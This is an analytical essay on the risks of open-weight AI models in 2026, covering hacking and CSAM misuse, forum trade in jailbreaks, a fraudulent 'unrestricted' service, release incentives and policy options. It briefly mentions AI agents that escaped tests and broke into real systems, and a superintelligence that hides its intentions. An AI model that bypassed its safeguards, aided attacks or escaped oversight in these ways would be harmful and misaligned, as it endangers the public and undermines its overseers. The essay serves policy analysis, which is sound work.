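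A developer may get more lasting protection by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats in some experiments, though one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether the approach can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use much the same skills.

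Whether a release does harm depends on what people could do without it. Researchers call the added harm its marginal risk. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine, an older open model or a stolen account for a closed model, the new release adds little risk. Zhang points out that such comparisons are hard to interpret unless everyone agrees on the baseline.

Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one developer's decision, but it can also hide the combined effect of many releases, because each release changes the baseline for the next. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical biology, other open models did about as well, so by that test the release added little. The next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss-120b and reach the same conclusion. If each of ten releases made attacks 10 per cent more common, attacks would end up about 2.6 times as common as at the start,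 yet each developer could truthfully claim to have changed very little.

### How criminals and governments have used open models

The clearest harm so far is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it, according to Casper and colleagues. The marginal risk is probably high, because a company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block such requests and close the user's account. Other people can use AI to find the images, but by then the harm has already begun, so containment does very little for the victims.

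The evidence on hacking is more mixed. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware. The figure comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because the groups may also have grown for other reasons.

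NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 also found one group using DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, and another using it to gather internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers liked the model because it was fairly powerful and had weak safeguards against hacking. Western models were "highly sought-after", but getting round their restrictions took much more effort.

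But Chinese hackers also used Western models. A group that TeamT5 calls Slime22 used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and a company that sells hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. So the open models seem to have made AI cheaper and easier to misuse, rather than making it available at all. Some of that effect may not even come from open weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, with no download needed.

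TeamT5's researchers had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful open model, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. If they are right, hardware costs limit misuse of the largest open models as well as efforts to improve them, at least until running them gets cheaper.

A case from July shows in more detail what one attacker gained. Poireault (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had recovered the logs. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), the hacker sent instructions to an AI agent through a messaging app. The agent searched for exposed servers, chose targets and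 tried published attack code on them without further help.

None of the agent's autonomous attacks succeeded. In one session it found 84 servers running a particular program, judged that only one might be vulnerable, and failed to break in. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. Unit 42 still considered the agent a working autonomous attack system because it had done hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes. The attack code was already public, so the model mainly saved labour. That could matter a good deal as models improve, because an attacker with more time can try more targets.

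Unit 42 discovered the operation only because the agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the hacker's files. Researchers are more likely to learn about attackers who make such mistakes, so the public record probably leaves out some of the more capable ones.

Criminals are also showing more interest in open models. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and that some forum members ranked models by how readily they complied with requests. When people run a model on rented servers, no model provider checks their requests or bans their accounts.

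But the most discussed subject on the forums was still how to make models ignore their safety rules. One seller offered a hacking tool that ran on stolen access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the keys' owners paid for the attacks. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which Bitsight could not verify. A criminal who can buy stolen access to a stronger closed model has less need for an open one, although a downloaded model has no key that the provider can cancel.

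Some products on these forums are frauds. In Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, researchers from the Russian company Positive Technologies and ITMO University describe the leaked code of a service that claimed to offer an unrestricted AI for hackers. The service was an open model from the French company Mistral with instructions to pretend it had no restrictions. Using an open model made the fraud easy, but the service mostly summarised public articles on cybersecurity, so customers got almost nothing they could not have read for free. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid.

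The same researchers analysed 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks. Only five involved autonomous or nearly autonomous action, and those included legal searches for flaws and tests in which AI agents escaped and broke into real systems.

Other criminal services run on closed models while pretending otherwise. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers described as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose restrictions they had bypassed. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said attackers had become more productive at reconnaissance, deception and writing malicious software. The May 2026 tracker described a move towards industrial-scale use of AI. The general growth in AI-assisted crime is a poor measure of the harm from open release, since closed models contribute to it too.

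### "Black October"

A harder test came in the autumn of 2026, because an open model had come close to the hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos in April. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued a few weeks before the end of October that GLM-5.3 had crossed that threshold and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked, with more attacks but not the sudden collapse some people had feared.

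A wave of serious software flaws then became public, and people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He expected an expensive change in how the industry maintains software. He took a report that cyberattack responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working.

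Lambert also described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. This shows that an open model can help produce a serious attack on widely used software. An attacker would still have to put the site online and get people to visit it, and Lambert stressed that finding a flaw is only one of several steps.

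The absence of a collapse is some evidence against the strongest predictions. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom Lambert quotes, said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". But October's events do not settle the argument about containment. Disclosed flaws could have risen because defenders are finding more of them, which is how containment should work, or because attackers are, and the rise does not show which models people used. A month or two is also too short to judge GLM-5.3, because intruders can stay hidden longer.

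### A laboratory trial with novices

The risk in biology is harder to judge from past attacks, because there have been so few. Researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks relevant to work with viruses. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

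These percentages represent only four or five people in each group, so a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI is wide, running from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, which suggests a modest benefit.

The result is reassuring about untrained people using the models of mid-2025. It does not cover the stronger models released since, or trained biologists, who might get more from the same advice because they can carry it out. Open models reached roughly the level of mid-2025's best closed models during the first half of 2026, so the trial is a reasonable guide to what a novice could have done with a free download at that time, but a weaker guide for the end of the year.

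The trial measures marginal risk by comparing AI with the internet. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs instead to compare that model with the AI people can already use. The difference could be close to zero if closed models give the same help, or large if their safeguards work and the open model has none.

### Warnings and the time to act on them

In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a different reason not to panic about open models. He thinks people will get warnings in time to respond, though he expects the warnings to come in different ways for an AI takeover and human misuse.

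Alexander argues that the lag between closed and open AIs would help protect against a takeover. If the best closed AIs are safe and an open one of the same strength would be dangerous, the closed AIs have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. He expects defenders to keep an advantage even after that. His argument depends on someone having learned to control the closed AIs, which he says nobody knows how to do yet. It also depends on the length of the lag, which most estimates from 2026 put at four to eight months, and on whether preparation takes months or years. A company can patch its software in six months, but a country would struggle to build new vaccine factories in that time.

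Alexander finds human misuse more troubling. He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after small ones, as they did after the September 11 attacks. Criminals with open models might cause billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to ban such models long before the internet collapses. He also expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. Most bioterrorism attempts so far have killed nobody, so an early AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and he thinks that would be enough to cause a ban.

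He admits that accepting such damage sounds callous. But he thinks campaigning for a ban in advance would use up all the political influence of people who worry about AI and still fail. He would rather save that influence for the danger of a superintelligence, which he expects to give no useful warning because it would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

The response to the Hugging Face break-in partly supports his view of politics. AsiaOne reported that alarmed American lawmakers proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. But a proposal is much less than a ban, and the agents that broke in ran on closed models.

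Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest objection to his argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the point where AI doubles the danger and the point where it multiplies it by a thousand. Going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings, which would take three years if the multiplier doubled every four months. The table gives the chance of no AI-assisted attempt over three years, and over shorter and longer intervals. The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes attempts happen independently.

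| Time for AI's effect to double | One attempt every five years | One every two years | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 4 months | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 8 months | 30% | 5% | Under 1% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more common as well as more deadly, which would considerably strengthen his case. With a four-month doubling time, an increase from one attempt every two years to one a year cuts the chance of no warning from 22 to 5 per cent. He also expects hacking to alarm governments even if no biological attack occurs. But a government that has seen damaging hacks may respond with rules about hacking and not restrict models with dangerous biological knowledge.

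An early attack warns people about AI only if investigators discover that AI was involved. If someone plans a small poisoning with a model on their own computer, no company has a log of the conversation. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats a major attack as credible and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. Governments could make some of those mistakes even after the first warning.

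A ban would also leave existing copies in circulation. If a government acted as soon as AI had doubled the danger, people would still have the models that doubled it. If the government took a year to act, and new open models kept doubling the danger every four months, people would have models that had raised it to sixteen times its original level.

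## Why do developers release such models, and where could release stop?

Nobody can take back a published model, so a developer's decision to publish matters more than most rules a government could make afterwards. Training a model near the frontier can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it isn't obvious why companies publish. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) explains release as a move in a race, in which a team that is behind may gain by giving its model away, while the leader usually loses by doing so.

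### Release as a move in the race

In their model, each team *i* starts from a position *d*ᵢ, the scientific progress it has made by itself. If it releases its AI, outsiders fix bugs and build extensions, and talented people become keener to join, so the team moves forward by δᵢ. Each rival *j* also moves forward, by Δᵢⱼ, because it can study the released work and build on it. Once every team has decided whether to release, team *i*'s payoff is

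*u*ᵢ = μᵢ − max μⱼ,

where μᵢ is its own final position and max μⱼ is the final position of its best rival. A team therefore gains by releasing if δᵢ is greater than the improvement in the best rival's position. The best rival may be a different team after the release, if the release lets that team overtake the others.

Suppose teams A, B and C start at 10, 8 and 4, and a release has these effects:

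| Team that releases | A gains | B gains | C gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

If A releases, it moves to 11 and B moves to 10, so A's lead falls from 2 points to 1. If B releases, its gap to A grows from 2 points to 2.5. A and B therefore both stay closed. If C releases, it moves to 5 and A moves only to 10.2, so C's gap to A shrinks from 6 points to 5.2. C therefore releases. With these numbers, each team's best choice is the same whatever the other two do.

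Mladenovic and colleagues think real races often look like this, because the leaders can learn little from a weaker team's work. If C caught up, its work would become more useful to A, and C would have a reason to stop publishing. A developer that cares only about winning is therefore least likely to publish when it is about to finish general AI. This makes the worst case in the original argument less likely but does not rule it out, because a team a few months behind would still publish, and a few months may be close enough if the final step is short.

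The model also allows partial release, such as publishing only the weights. In the model, gains are proportional to the share released, so a team that would lose by publishing everything usually also loses by publishing half. A real developer may do better, since publishing the weights can bring it most of the publicity while its data and methods stay private.

The payoff leaves out harm to people outside the race. The paper measures social welfare as total scientific progress, and by that standard even the leader should release, because doing so would add 7 points across the three teams. C's release adds 1.7 points of progress. If it also did 5 points of damage to outsiders, the world would be 3.3 points worse off, but C would still release because its own payoff would still rise by 0.8. A government could change that decision through testing requirements or legal liability that lowered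 C's payoff from releasing by more than 0.8.

Mladenovic and colleagues did not estimate any of these gains from data. C's payoff in their model is also higher when it loses by less, which makes sense only if the race continues and C still has a chance to catch up.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Most of the strongest open models of 2026 came from developers in C's position. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were about four to eight months behind the best closed models. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), those models fell short of expectations. Meta then released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Mistral, which made its name with open models, also trails the leaders. Anthropic, one of the leaders, sells access to its models and keeps the weights private.

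OpenAI, an apparent exception, was also a leader when it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but its closest rivals probably learned little from the release because they already had stronger models. In the paper, each team makes a single choice about its work, whereas a real company can publish a weaker model for the goodwill and keep its best one private.

Competition among the Chinese companies fits the model less well. A release by Z.ai probably helps Moonshot and DeepSeek more than it helps OpenAI. If Z.ai mainly wanted to beat its Chinese rivals, it would do better not to release. It may care more about how far it is behind the American leaders, or it may want something the model leaves out, such as customers.

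Chinese developers have found customers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report from November on American companies' use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, 60 per cent of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share could be higher, because the figure excludes companies that run a downloaded model themselves. Low prices explain some of this demand, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text, but openness matters too. Airbnb is quoted in the congressional report as saying that closed models offered only "limited flexibility", and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

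The congressional report calls the releases a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. That may be true, but a company that only wanted more customers would behave much the same way.

Bostrom described other motives in 2017. A company may give software away because it sells something people need in order to use it. Openness also helps with hiring, because many good researchers want to publish work that shows other employers what they can do. Nvidia fits the first description, since it publishes open models and sells the chips that run them. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains that open models widen Nvidia's market beyond a handful of leading AI companies.

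A developer with motives like these might keep publishing even after catching up with the frontier, because its profits would not depend on being ahead. Release would then be less likely to stop by itself than the race model implies.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Microsoft published an open letter on 24 July, eight days after the launch of Kimi K3, with Nvidia among the signatories. At the time, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first 25 signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed later, but Anthropic did not.

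The signatories defended open models on economic as well as security grounds. They argued that a hospital or a small company can adapt an open model to its own needs without paying frontier prices for every task or being locked in to one supplier. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a normal technique that lawmakers should not confuse with theft (Microsoft hosts the full text).

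A company's signature on a letter is weak evidence of what it wants from the government. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position opposed to that of advocates of openness. After OpenAI signed, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* said that OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights.

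Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not it published the weights. He thought a ban on Chinese models would mostly protect American AI companies from competition, since the people he worried about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

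Amodei proposed three narrower measures, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026): tighter controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that open models necessarily help defenders. He feared that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

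In a post on Astral Codex Ten the following month, Alexander found this statement ambiguous. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so a policy of welcoming only harmless models could soon exclude all the best ones. Critics pointed out that Anthropic would benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's position defensible in principle but noted that it came from a company with plenty of capital.

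Both sides have money at stake, so financial motives are a weaker reason to favor one side over the other. The two sides would still disagree about biology if neither had a financial interest.

### What governments allow

The American government supports open models. In August it agreed a framework under which companies let officials test powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the voluntary tests would apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that American open models would be exempt, however capable. Most proposals for managing the risk recommend the reverse, because a company can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but not an open one.

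In November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just got his job back after resigning over a scandal. According to people familiar with the matter, President Trump had intervened partly because he saw Huang as a protector of American open models.

Officials in Washington view Chinese open models less favorably, but the government had not restricted them by late November. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The congressional report instead recommended building better American open models, which Uren considered its best idea. If the United States followed that advice, more well-funded developers would release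 near-frontier models.

American policy could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure from both parties for tighter chip controls, but no comparable pressure to restrict open weights.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the rules dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with tests for dangerous abilities.

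The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from certain duties, unless the Act classes their models as posing systemic risk. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that the exemption leaves developers more money for research, and in their game it makes release more attractive. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out safety measures for developers of all general-purpose models to take before release. Since nobody can monitor a downloaded model, the code encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings to the people who will build on their work.

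Alexander found that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral on open weights, although supporters of open weights sometimes assume these organisations are campaigning against them. A few organisations propose policies that would rule out open weights, but they describe this as an unfortunate side effect.

### Lower thresholds for open models

Governments have acknowledged that restricting open releases would be one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang found no clear mechanism for doing it. Many developers do have their own safety policies, which commit them to adding safeguards or limiting access if a model passes a certain level of ability in a dangerous subject.

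In November 2026, Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI adapted this approach to open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Suppose a company can block nine in ten attempts to misuse a model on its own servers. If the same number of people tried to misuse an open version, it would do more harm unless it were at most a tenth as useful to them.

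They also recommend measuring what a well-funded group could get a model to do after retraining it, because the model's behaviour on release day is a poor guide to this. The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model in full, should stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. The boundaries can move as society's defences improve, so a model that is too dangerous to release today might be acceptable later.

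This approach depends on tests finding dangers before release. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that waited for proof of safety might never publish a strong model. If it instead published whenever its tests found nothing, it would sometimes release a dangerous model and be unable to undo the release.

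The framework also leaves out loss of control, the main danger in Alexander's original argument, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A threshold for loss of control would have to be based on how much a model helps people build a better one. Major developers already study automated AI research as a threat, so such a test is possible in principle.

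A threshold also has little effect if each developer sets its own, because one company can release a model that another considers too dangerous. Compulsory tests would solve this within one country. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks objected that a regulator would create long queues and handicap the United States, because China would not accept the same limits. Z.ai helped write the framework, which is some evidence that Chinese developers might accept limits, but helping to write voluntary guidance does not commit the company to accepting enforcement.

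### Delay and vetted access

Z.ai says it staged the release of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then let more people use it over the internet, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Delay is useful if people can do something with the time. In the earlier model of the race, lengthening the open-model lag from four months to eight cut the chance of a careless winner from about 14 per cent to under 1 per cent. Open developers could lengthen the lag by waiting another four months before each release, but they would all have to wait, since the first to publish sets the lag for everyone. A developer that waits also loses customers to competitors that release sooner. For biological threats, a few more months would achieve little if the defence takes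 years.

A developer can also offer the weights only to people it has vetted, such as academic researchers and security companies. These users can examine and adapt the model in ways that a closed service does not allow. The developer has to rely on its own vetting and on the users' ability to protect the files. If 200 organisations each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 per cent. Legal conditions offer weak protection once the weights have leaked. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people connected with China's military allegedly used them anyway.

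The objection about power is harder to answer. Somebody has to decide who deserves access, and the people left out depend on that decision. Alexander describes open weights as the only way for users to truly own an AI. Without them, he suggests, people might enter a world that runs on AI as "corporate serfs" instead of "free yeomen", though he thinks there are other, harder ways to avoid this. A public body could do the vetting instead of a company, but Hibbard's worry about agents who control a decisive technology would apply to it too.

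### Publishing only safety work

Bostrom thought some kinds of openness were probably good in both the short and long term. A developer could publish its safety methods and goals, and let outsiders help with safety work and supervise its plans, without releasing the code that makes its AI capable.

This could help even if some competitors are careless, because careful groups would lose less time to safety work. In the earlier race model, careful groups with no lead and six months of safety work lose to a careless group 30 per cent of the time. If published methods cut the work to three months, the figure falls to 18 per cent. Methods that depend on the details of a finished system would save less time, since each group would have to adapt them.

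Bostrom's proposal assumes that people can separate safety research from other research. Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights, so outsiders without them could read about a method but not test it on a frontier model. They could test it on a weaker open model, but that model might not have the same faults. The proposal also leaves a few developers in control of the capable systems, even though Bostrom listed a lower risk of monopoly as a possible benefit of wider openness.

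### Controlling the hardware

A government could allow release but limit what people can build afterwards. This approach depends on the final step to general AI needing a lot of computing power. It currently has the most official support, at least against China. On 16 November, the Trump administration announced rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to train models on these chips in Southeast Asian data centres without importing them.

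Export controls might also weaken future open models, because Chinese developers have published most of the best open models so far. But they do nothing about weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues, however, that export controls still work after publication if they are applied at the right chokepoints, and only then.

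Critics say chip controls mainly encourage China to build its own chip industry. If that happens, the United States will lose its influence over Chinese hardware. The controls would also not restrict a careless American company that already owns a large data centre, and they would restrict no one if Byrnes is right that one gaming processor could be enough for general AI. A stricter system that licensed all large training runs would cover the American company, but it would let whoever issued the licences decide who may build general AI.

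### Waiting for harm

Alexander would restrict nothing until open models cause visible damage. He doubts that open weights can last, but he thinks their defenders might prove him wrong and that the possible benefits justify letting them try. Waiting also avoids a restriction that might be unnecessary. His approach depends on early attacks being small enough to survive and obvious enough to make governments act.

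Özcan and colleagues disagree. They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that by the time there is clear evidence of harm, people will already have the models that caused it.

Alexander's policy covers only misuse by people, and he would not wait for harm before acting against a superintelligence. If a published model needed only a little more work to become general AI, the first sign of trouble might be that somebody had already done that work.
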